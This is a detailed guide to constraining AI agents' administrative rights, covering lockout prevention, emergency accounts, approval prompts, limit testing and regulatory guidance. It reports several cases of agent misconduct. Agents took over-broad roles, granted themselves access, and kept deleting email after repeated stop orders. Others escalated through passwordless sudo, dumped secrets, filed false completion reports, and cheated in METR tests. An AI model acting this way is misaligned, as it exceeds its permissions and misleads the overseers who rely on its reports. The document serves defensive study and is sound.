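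| Request quota for a service | A separate key with its own limit for each agent | One agent's unused share goes to waste |
| Disk | A storage limit for each account | Heavy reading and searching slow everyone down |
| Lock file | A folder the agent's account can't write to | A crashed task leaves its lock behind, and a person has to remove it |

All of these arrangements assume that the agent isn't root.

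## Granting administrative rights without risking a lockout

Some jobs, such as adding a user account, installing a driver or changing who may log in, need administrative rights because they alter settings that only root or another administrator can write. An agent can still do most of this work without those rights if it prepares the change and somebody else applies it.

### Whether the agent needs the rights at all

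On the rented server, the agent could have written a corrected copy of the SSH settings in its own folder without installing it. A person, or a fixed program running as root, could then have compared the copy with the original, found lines that nobody had approved, and rejected it.

A proposal also shows when an agent is asking for too much access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude was supposed to set up read-only access to billing but chose a cloud role with full control of the account. An automated check stopped it.

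The agent's account must lack permission to apply the change, or the agent may apply it without proposing it first. Vuppala's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an agent whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent tried to grant the access itself.

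The official guidance in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from four other countries, is stricter still. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to forbid them to change their own privileges. Taken literally, the limit on tasks would keep agents away from login settings altogether, and many teams will ignore it. Forbidding agents to change their own privileges takes almost no effort.

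### Four ways to grant them

| Grant | What the agent can change | Main weakness | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full root | Everything on the machine | One wrong line can shut everyone out | Disposable virtual machines |
| List of allowed commands | Whatever those commands can change | Many commands can do far more than the job requires | Fixed commands, such as restarting one web server |
| Narrow helper program | Only what the helper's code allows | Someone has to write and maintain it | Changes that come up often |
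| Timed elevation | Whatever the temporary role covers | Damage takes seconds | Rare jobs, with a narrow role |

A command list controls which programs an agent can start as root, but not what those programs do afterwards. Suppose an agent may run `cp` as root so that it can install new settings for a web server. `cp` can copy any file over any other, so a wrong destination could overwrite the settings of `sshd` or sudo's own policy file. Let $E(c)$ be the changes that the allowed command $c$ can make as root. The agent's permissions are then

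$$P = \bigcup_c E(c)$$

If even one command on the list can write to any file, $P$ includes the policy file that contains the list, so the agent effectively has full root. Text editors and `apt` both have this problem.

The sudoers manual, which Arch Linux publishes online, warns that a wildcard meant to let someone read one log file also matches any other file names added to the command. It describes a rule that allows everything except a few forbidden commands as "advisory at best". It also warns that even if sudo stops an allowed program from starting other programs, that program can still overwrite files as root.

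`sudoedit` is safer because a rule can limit it to one file. That limit is enough for the login message in the manual's example, but an agent allowed to edit the SSH settings could still write the line that stopped the service.

A helper is a small program that runs as root and accepts only a few inputs, such as a tool that can change just one SSH setting. The agent can use sudo only to run the helper. The agent mustn't be able to edit the helper. As an added check, the sudo policy can store a fingerprint of the program so that sudo won't run an altered version.

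Granting administrative rights for a limited time shortens the period in which a stray command can do harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. But an agent can do a lot of damage in seconds, so the temporary role should be as narrow as a permanent one.

Timed elevation can also cause a lockout. In Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory of user accounts, an administrator can be "eligible" for a role, which means they must activate it when they need it, sometimes with a colleague's approval. If activation requires approval and nobody has chosen approvers, the active top administrators have to approve requests. If every top administrator is only eligible, none are active, so no one can approve a request. An agent told to tighten security could cause this by converting permanent roles to eligible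 ones, even though each change would look like good practice.

### Leaving a way back in

The most important rule is that an agent must not be able to change every route by which people can regain access. Let $R$ be the set of routes, $D(r)$ everything that route $r$ needs in order to work, and $C$ everything the agent can change. The rule requires

$$D(r) \cap C = \varnothing \quad \text{for at least one } r \in R$$

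An agent with root on a server can lock out every administrator at once, even if they have separate accounts, because all the accounts depend on the same `sshd` and the same account files. A reserve account on that server doesn't help, because it depends on them too. The way back in has to be outside the machine, such as the hosting company's rescue system, and the agent must not have the password for the hosting company's website.

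For a cloud directory, the usual answer is an emergency account. Microsoft recommends at least two, with these properties:

- The top administrator role is permanently active, so nobody has to approve its use.
- The account signs in differently from everyday administrators. If they use a phone app, it uses a physical security key.
- It doesn't depend on the company's own login servers, and policies that block sign-ins don't apply to it.
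- The keys are in fireproof safes in separate places, and several authorised people can get to them.
- Every sign-in alerts the other administrators, who afterwards review what happened.

Such an account is a deliberate exception to least privilege, justified because an emergency account that follows the same rules as the others is likely to fail along with them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Break glass account setup* includes these accounts in its baseline for cloud systems.

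An AI agent clearing out unused accounts might delete an emergency account, because the account has no named user and may go months without a sign-in. Microsoft advises keeping these accounts' credentials out of automated clean-ups. Administrators should withhold the agent's permission to delete these accounts rather than rely on its instructions to protect them.

Emergency accounts also need testing at least every 90 days and after staff changes. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that without these tests, an organisation may discover during a crisis that the credentials have expired or that someone has disabled the account.

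Large networks often have a separate console connection that still works when the main network doesn't. In *junos config commit question*, a thread on the NANOG mailing list for network operators, one operator recalls that a coworker made a mistaken change and another coworker had to undo it through such a console.

Backups allow recovery only if the agent's credentials can't delete them, and at PocketOS they could. A simple way to prevent this is to have the backup system log in to the server with its own credentials and fetch the files, so that the server has no access to the backups. The backups should include login settings and account lists as well as data.

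A second administrator is useful if they have separate credentials, are available while the agent works, and have an account the agent can't disable.

### Tightening a server's login settings

Suppose an agent has to disable root login over SSH and turn off password logins, so that only keys work. Ubuntu's *OpenSSH server* warns that a mistake in these settings can lock people out if SSH is their only way in. Flavio Copes' *Harden SSH without locking yourself out* says that the order of the steps matters more than the settings, and that the first step is to confirm that key login works.

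The agent then writes two lines in a file in its own folder, `PermitRootLogin no` and `PasswordAuthentication no`. A helper running as root and a person do the rest:

1. **Check the syntax.** The helper saves the current settings, adds the new file and runs `sshd -t`, which reads the configuration without starting the service. Salivity's *Validate SSH Configuration Syntax on Ubuntu* explains that the command prints nothing if all is well. If it reports an error, the helper removes the file.
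2. **Keep a second session open.** The person logs in separately, becomes root and leaves that window alone.
3. **Set the reversal.** The helper schedules a script that will restore the saved settings and restart SSH in ten minutes. On most Linux systems, `systemd-run --on-active=10min --unit=ssh-revert` followed by the script's path does this.
4. **Apply the change.** The helper restarts SSH.
5. **Test a new login.** The person connects from a new window with the usual account and key, checks that sudo works, and confirms that the server refuses a password.
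6. **Cancel the reversal.** The person runs `systemctl stop ssh-revert.timer`.

| Step left out | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Syntax check | SSH stops and doesn't start again, as on the rented server. The reversal repairs it after ten minutes. |
| Second session | If the new login fails, nobody can repair the settings straight away, and everyone waits for the reversal. |
| Reversal | The open session is the only quick way to make repairs. If that connection drops, the console is all that remains. |
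| Applying the change | The new login succeeds because SSH still uses the old settings. Any fault appears at the next restart, perhaps weeks later. |
| New login | Someone cancels the reversal on trust, and a valid but wrong setting becomes permanent. |
| Cancelling the reversal | The change disappears after ten minutes, while the agent's report says it is in place. |

Step 5 includes a new login because the syntax check accepts a valid line that admits only the wrong user. It also includes a password test because `sshd` keeps the first value it reads for most settings, so an earlier file can override the new value without producing an error.

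A person should do the last two steps, because a new login with the agent's key proves only that the agent can get in.

Some network equipment has this kind of reversal built in. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes a mode in which a device returns to its previous settings unless someone confirms the change within a set time, ten minutes by default. One operator in the NANOG thread allows five minutes and sets an egg timer for three, to avoid forgetting to confirm and losing a good change.

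The script can restore only what it saved, so it also needs copies of any keys or accounts the change deletes. Restarting the machine discards a timer set with `systemd-run`, so nobody should reboot while waiting for one. A timer wouldn't have helped with Shlegeris's desktop, because the machine couldn't start.

### The same precautions in a cloud directory

Suppose an agent proposes letting administrators sign in to Entra ID only from company-managed devices. Each step on the server has a rough equivalent in this case.

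| On the server | In the directory | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Run the policy in report-only mode, which records what it would have blocked | Administrators find out that their laptops aren't registered when the policy shuts them out |
| Second session | Exempt the emergency accounts, and have a second administrator ready | The policy blocks everyone who could switch it off |
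| Timed reversal | Schedule a job, under a separate identity, that switches the policy off | Someone has to sign in to undo the policy, which the policy may prevent |
| Restart | Apply the policy to a few people first, then to everyone | A mistake affects all administrators at once |
| New login | Sign in from a private browser window, then test an emergency account | People who are already signed in don't notice the fault |
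| Cancelling | Cancel the scheduled job | The policy switches itself off and nobody notices |

A team may have to build the timed reversal itself. The job that runs the reversal needs permission to change policies, so the agent must not have the job's credentials. Ten minutes may be too short, because a directory can take a while to apply a new policy everywhere. Microsoft also suggests preparing policies in advance that administrators can switch on during an outage to restore access for the most important users.

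### What an approver has to see

All of this relies on a person to approve the change, and people often approve dangerous actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what helps. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the problem isn't visible in the request.

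Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
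| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gave them more information. It is less certain that stating the consequence helped, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

For the SSH change, an approver should see the original request, the exact lines that will change, and the effect on people, such as "Sam and Priya have no key on this server and will no longer be able to log in." The approval should apply only to those exact changes, so any later edit needs a new approval.

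Most prompts show much less. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, approves whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts also show whether an action is recoverable. For an administrative change, the prompt would state whether a reversal is scheduled and when it will run.

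### Approving by habit

Even a well-written permission prompt doesn't help if users don't read it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they read some of what it shows them, though they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code. Partway through each session, the research firm running it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's Auto mode, an automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

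The testers had nothing of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product. The automated check also did less well on real cases. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account from Anthropic, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough for people to do them carefully.

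The participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had never worked in software, but they did much better than Anthropic's testers. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which nobody had asked for, such as reading private messages. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. The prompts were few and in plain language, which may partly explain the gap, though the two tests are too different for a direct comparison.

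Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually approved when the system asked. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan assigned some of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomized, but it doesn't support the idea that asking less often makes people more careful.

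An agent with administrative rights should never be allowed to make a change that could close the last way back into the system, such as changing an emergency account. It should have to ask for approval before making any of a short list of other serious changes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the people running the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

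### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, quoted in Willison (2026), this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent's software replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary. The summary left out her instruction, and the agent started deleting emails.

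Over the next three minutes, Yue sent messages from her phone including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on until she ran to the computer running it and stopped it there. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed one. According to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), she called it a "rookie mistake".

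It isn't clear how much she lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) has "reportedly tried to delete" in its heading, and the agent mentioned moving messages to the trash in one of its comments. Messages in the trash can usually be recovered for a while.

Yue's rule was sensible, but it and her orders to stop existed only as text in the conversation. If the agent's credential had allowed it only to read and label messages, it couldn't have deleted anything even if it lost the rule. If it did need to delete messages, an enforcement point could have held each deletion until she approved it, and compaction wouldn't have affected that check.

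### Recovering from a lockout

1. **Stop the agent.** Someone should end its process, along with any sub-agents and scheduled jobs, because a message in the chat may not work. If the agent runs on the machine that nobody can reach, the hosting company's website may offer a way to pause that machine. If a timed reversal is due soon and the agent is no longer running, it's usually best to wait for it.
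2. **Withdraw its credentials.** This prevents a restarted agent, or a forgotten copy, from continuing. It can take several steps. Okta, which sells login services, requires an administrator to disable an agent's record, its linked application and its authorisation server by hand, and then to revoke any tokens that are still valid.
3. **Use the reserve route.** One person signs in with the emergency account or through the console, and tells the other administrators that the alert is genuine. Anyone who still has a working session should keep it open.
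4. **Restore access.** The safest repair is usually the smallest, such as putting back one saved file. It helps to copy the faulty settings first, because they are evidence. Everyone's access then needs checking, because a repair can leave some keys missing, as it did root's on the rented server.
5. **Review the log.** The review should establish what the agent changed, which permission allowed it, and whether anyone approved it. This requires a log that the agent couldn't edit, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving agents no write access to logs.

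The first two steps can swap places. If the agent runs on another company's servers, withdrawing its credentials may be the quickest way to stop it. If everyone is locked out of the directory that issued those credentials, someone must first sign in through the reserve route, and should disable the agent before repairing anything else.

The owner of the rented server had the same agent help with the repair, but a person with a saved copy of the settings wouldn't have needed the agent's help. Before the agent gets its access back, someone should remove the permission that made the lockout possible.

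## Testing that the limits hold

The person approving an agent's deployment normally gets a description of its limits, which can be wrong without anyone noticing. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that one of its researchers ran agents from a web dashboard that should have required a Google login. A flaw in the AI-written code silently disabled the login check, which led to the theft of an API key. The approver should therefore ask for test results.

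### The test list

The tester should attempt each forbidden action with the agent's account and credentials instead of asking the agent to try it, because a refusal would show only how the model behaved that time. If the agent's Linux account is called `agent`, an administrator can run `sudo -u agent touch /srv/live/probe`, which tries to create an empty file in the live folder as that account. This tests the account's permissions but not a sandbox around it, so the tester should repeat the attempt through every tool the agent has.

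Each test attempts an action that the limit should block. If the limit is missing, the action will succeed, so the test needs a disposable target. It also needs a permitted action for comparison, because every request fails when a service is down, and that could be mistaken for a working limit.

| Test | Expected result | What should still work |
|---|---|---|
| Write outside the workspace, directly and through a link | An error, and no new file | Writing inside the workspace |
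| Stop a dummy job that belongs to another agent | An error, and the job keeps running | Stopping the agent's own job |
| Disable a test user, add a login key for it, edit the SSH settings | An error each time, and nothing changes | Saving a proposed change in the agent's folder |
| Use an expired token, then a revoked one | The service refuses both | A current token |
| Edit the agent's own rules, or delete a line from its log | An error, and the attempt appears in the log | Adding new entries to the log |
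| Switch off the enforcement point, then send a request | The request fails | Requests after a restart |
| Stop the agent while it has a sub-agent and a background job | All three end | Other people's jobs |
| Use the reserve login from outside the machine | It works, and other administrators get an alert | Undoing a test change to the login settings |

The tester should also check for a refresh token nearby. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, calls one "a long-lived secret by another name" in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026).

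Any failure on this list should block the deployment, even if every other test passes, because a single action the limits fail to stop, such as disabling the reserve login, can cause a lockout. The team should run the list again whenever the agent gets a new tool, role or model.

### Ordinary faults

In daily work, an agent often reaches a limit because something ordinary has gone wrong. The PocketOS agent, for example, found a credential that didn't match. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which catalogues publicly reported incidents, found that most of the harm came from incidents with no attacker.

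In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues tested how agents react to such faults. They gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or running a script, and introduced one fault, such as a missing file or a website error. They looked for unsafe behaviour of at least medium severity, which included reading private files, weakening access controls and emailing strangers. A language model labelled the type and severity of each behaviour. Experts checked 260 behaviours and agreed with the model on 96.5% of the types and 89.2% of the severity ratings.

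Unsafe behaviour appeared in 1,244 of 1,920 runs (64.8%), across all eight models and all four agent systems. The count seems to include actions that agents planned or attempted without success. Agents mentioned only about half of these behaviours in their final reports.

The type of fault made a large difference. The table shows GPT-5's total results on each of the four faults in local files and software, with 72 runs per fault.

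| Fault | Reading files outside the task | Gaining extra privileges | Changing access controls | Revealing private content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file | 53 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Missing software library | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permission denied | 7 | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Protected file that needs sudo | 27 | 44 | 5 | 45 |

A missing library caused almost no trouble, perhaps because the obvious response is to install it or report it. The "permission denied" row matters most here, because every limit on an agent produces refusals. Yang and colleagues had tested only temporary errors, and this experiment shows that agents also respond to a refusal by seeking more privileges. They could get them because sudo required no password.

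The last row is debatable, because the user had asked for a value in the protected file, and someone who leaves sudo open may well want the agent to use it. But one agent's behaviour is hard to defend either way. After the system refused it access to a file, it searched the machine and learned from sudo's log that it could use sudo too. It then printed all the settings and secrets in its environment, including the researchers' own OpenAI key, and took the answer from there without opening the file.

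In another run, an agent looking for a missing file on a researcher's website went on to download every text file from the researcher's code repositories, including a safety benchmark containing requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI blocked the account the agent was using, and the university's administration and campus security became involved. The lockout didn't result from write access, so the relevant protection would have been a limit on which sites the agent could reach.

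Jha and colleagues found no benefit from letting GPT-5 reason for longer. Five of the 13 behaviours became more common in newer and larger OpenAI models, though the team ran far fewer tests on those models. The newest model they tested was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the rates may not hold for current agents.

A second round of tests should therefore give the agent real tasks and break something in each. The tester can delete an input file, remove permission to read another, make a web page return an error or use up a quota. The agent passes if it reports the fault and stops, or finds another way within its assignment, and changes nothing else. The tester has to confirm this from the system's logs rather than rely on the agent's report. In 80 of 120 runs with a missing web page, Codex's final report contained false or unsupported claims.

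Errors also made runs two to three times longer, and runs with unsafe behaviour were longer still. Jha and colleagues suggest stopping an agent that takes far more steps than its task normally needs, though this would also end some runs with no unsafe behaviour.

### Five measures and a worked example

The results of these task runs need several numbers, because any one of them is easy to improve at the expense of the others.

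- The share of harmful actions prevented is $b/h$, where $h$ is how many harmful actions the test included and $b$ how many the limits blocked.
- The share of legitimate actions wrongly refused is $f = r/g$, where $g$ is how many legitimate actions the agent tried and $r$ how many the limits refused.
- The share of tasks completed counts only tasks that finished without harm to anything else.
- Approvals are the number of times per task that the agent had to ask a person.
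- Delay is the extra time per task compared with a run without limits, including the time spent waiting for people.

Suppose a test has 50 tasks, each needing ten legitimate actions, and the tester adds 20 harmful actions aimed at dummy targets.

| Measure | No limits | Refuse everything | Permissions fitted to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions prevented | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
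| Legitimate actions refused | 0 of 500 | 500 of 500 | 10 of 500 |
| Tasks completed | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Approvals per task | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Delay per task | 0 | Not measurable | 40 seconds |

A policy that refuses every action gets a perfect safety score and requires no approvals, but it prevents the agent from doing any work. The deny-list in the LeaseGuard test came close to this.

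(In the "no limits" column, all 50 tasks count as complete because the tester sent the harmful actions separately.)

The example also shows how quickly wrong refusals add up. If each one ends its task, and they fall at random, a task of $m$ actions succeeds with probability

$$(1-f)^m$$

If 2% of an agent's actions are refused, it completes 82% of 10-action tasks and 36% of 50-action tasks. An agent that can ask for the missing permission will complete more of them, but it will also need more approvals.

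The number of approvals an organisation can handle depends on its staff. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports a disagreement between two US officials in October 2026. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a person always has to be in the loop, while Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that, after cutbacks, agencies could keep a person involved at every step. An organisation could at least estimate the workload by counting the approvals in a trial.

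A fixed permission check needs only one test until somebody changes the configuration, because it gives the same answer every time. An agent's behaviour varies, so it needs many runs. After $n$ runs without a harmful action, the true rate could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and the result applies only to the kinds of task in the test. This is a good practical reason to rely on permissions where possible.

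### What METR's 44 incidents can show

An approver might hope to get the rate from published incidents instead. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is one of the more careful collections, with 44 cases so far in which agents deliberately went against what their users wanted. METR gathered them in three ways:

- 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do. METR had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and kept the ones that looked most interesting after a quick review.
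- 24 came from public documents. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of these and an OpenAI blog post the other three.
- Two came anonymously from companies taking part in a METR assessment.

The collection shows that such behaviour happens, mostly without a test designed to provoke it, and it gives testers ideas for what to try. It can't show how often the behaviour happens, because it doesn't record how many runs went well. The large share of cases from Anthropic doesn't mean that Anthropic's models misbehave more, since a company that publishes long system cards will supply more cases. The collection also leaves out honest mistakes, such as the misplaced line in the rented server's SSH settings.

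METR notes that none of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from a log, and that routine monitoring could therefore have caught all 44. This is mildly reassuring, but an agent that erased its traces well probably wouldn't have ended up in the collection. METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies didn't notice or report.

The number of incidents is uncertain. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga writes that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026, and puts the likely total at over 80.

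*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of those runs (8.2%). Because the count includes uneventful runs, it gives a usable rate for that challenge, but the rate hardly applies to an agent that files invoices. A team can calculate its own rate if it logs every task, not just the ones that went wrong.

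### How permissions grow, and how to remove them

An agent that passes the tests on its first day may fail them later, because its permissions tend to grow. Somebody adds one to unblock an urgent task and forgets to remove it. The agent takes on a second job and keeps the permissions from the first. A service adds new functions to an existing role, and every account with that role gets them. The agent can also gain access through credentials that people leave in files it can read, and these don't appear on any list of its permissions.

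An audit every few months can reverse this:

1. Export everything the agent's account can do, including what it inherits from groups and roles. This list, $G$, has to come from the systems that enforce the permissions, because the original request may be out of date.
2. Take from the logs the set $U$ of permissions the agent has used in the last 90 days. The candidates for removal are $G \setminus U$.
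3. Ask the agent's owner about each candidate. If a job runs once a year, the agent can get the permission back for that day.
4. Suspend the candidates for two weeks before deleting them, so that restoring one is easy.
5. Run the test list again.

The audit should also review the permissions in $U$, because an agent may have been regularly cancelling other people's jobs. It should leave emergency accounts alone.

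Exceptions are easier to keep from accumulating if each one has an end date from the start. Vuppala describes a stricter limit, in which the agent gets authority for a single action, such as submitting one access request for one dashboard. That authority lapses if the agent doesn't use it, and a different dashboard needs a new confirmation.

### When several agents' permissions combine

Auditing accounts one at a time can miss what agents can do together. Suppose a support agent can write to a ticket queue, and an IT agent reads the queue and can disable staff accounts. The support agent can't disable accounts itself, but a mistaken ticket from it could lead the IT agent to lock somebody out.

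*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* proposes drawing a map of such links. There is a possible link from agent $U$ to agent $V$ if $U$ can write somewhere that $V$ can read, or if the two can message each other. To keep only the important links, the method places all the company's systems in a tree, with the company at the top and departments below it, and gives each pair of systems a distance

$$d = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

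$D$ is the depth of the lowest unit that contains both systems, and $F$ ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive the systems are. For agents that share a resource, the link counts if the largest distance between anything $U$ can write and anything $V$ can read reaches the company's threshold.

Suppose the IT agent also reads the staff directory. The ticket queue belongs to the support department and the directory to IT, so only the whole company contains both, and $D = 0$. With $F = 1.5$ for the directory, $d = 1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. If the threshold is 0.5, the link counts. The support agent's effective permissions then include everything the IT agent can do:

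$$A_{\text{eff}}(U) = A(U) \cup \bigcup_{V \text{ reachable from } U} A(V)$$

This is a worst case, and the paper is clear that a link doesn't prove that one agent can command the other.

The distance is less helpful for lockouts. If the ticket queue also belonged to IT, $D$ would be 1 and $d$ only about 0.19, so the link would disappear from the map even though a bad ticket could still disable the same accounts. A small team would do better to set the threshold to zero, which keeps every link, and first check the links that lead to an agent that controls logins. To test one, the team can use the support agent's account to file a ticket to disable a test user. The IT agent should hold the request until a person confirms it.

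### What NIST and OWASP ask for

The US standards agency NIST and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, approach all this from different ends. NIST mostly describes controls to build, while OWASP's Agentic Top 10 describes ways that agents fail. (The names of recent NIST documents refer to "super intelligence", which US federal agencies now have to use as their word for AI.)

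| Guidance | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's ten tenets for agent identity | A separate identity for each agent, temporary and revocable access, records the agent can't alter | Published October 27, 2026, with a practical guide to follow |
| Key practices from NIST and two security agencies | Least privilege, limited network access, a way to stop agents quickly, tests before deployment, drills | Voluntary, published October 16, 2026 |
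| NIST's control overlays | Detailed security controls for single agents and groups of agents | Still proposed |
| OWASP's Agentic Top 10 | Kinds of failure, including unsafe use of a permitted tool and action outside the agent's scope | In use as a way to classify incidents |

NIST's ten tenets come closest to what an approver needs. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that they followed more than 600 responses to the February draft and name privilege creep, the growth described above, as a threat. NIST concedes that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. Its more detailed work is further behind. The page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* has a draft outline only for the predictive AI overlay, and the two overlays for agents are still proposed use cases.

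NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It advises having both people and AI systems test the controls, but using AI only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm a critical system. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance also recommends that work start, or resume after an incident, only when leadership is satisfied. The Mitiga executive objects that the guidance's list of things to monitor leaves out accounts and tokens, which a deployed agent acts through. Mitiga sells security services, but the objection is fair, and the tenets partly fill the gap.

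OWASP's list is useful for finding gaps in a set of tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which sorts incidents by OWASP's categories, defines tool misuse as an agent using a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its granted privileges. The tests listed above can't catch this, because the system would correctly allow the action. Catching it requires the runs with real tasks and ordinary faults.

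### What US banks changed

Banks went through a version of this exercise in 2026. A Reuters report of November 23, which Hindustan Times carried as *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, relies on unnamed sources. It gives the number of sources for each change but doesn't identify which banks made it.

| Reported change | Sources |
|---|---|
| Keeping agents away from critical systems and getting better at spotting harmful activity | 4 |
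| Reviewing kill switches, and studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials | 4 |
| Testing, strengthening or extending access controls that already existed | 3 |
| Narrower credentials, and test systems kept apart from live ones | 2 |
| Limits on how long an agent can run and how much work it can do | 1 |
| Testing backup processes for work such as loans and fraud detection, in case an agent has to stop | 1 |

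The banks were reacting to tests in July in which OpenAI's models got past their restrictions and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No bank had suffered such an incident. The Daily Record (2026) had reported in June that two US bank regulators were already asking about kill switches in routine examinations, so the July incidents probably sped up work that banks would have had to do anyway.

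It makes sense to include the backup processes in an acceptance test, because a team that can't manage without its agent will hesitate to stop it, however well the switch works.

A survey of 230 US banking professionals in the first half of 2026 suggests that many banks are poorly prepared for AI risks. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks, sponsored the survey. When asked where their bank was least prepared, 34% of respondents chose kill switches and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, combines the two figures, but the respondents were individual bankers rather than banks, and a bank whose weakest point is its kill switch may still have one.
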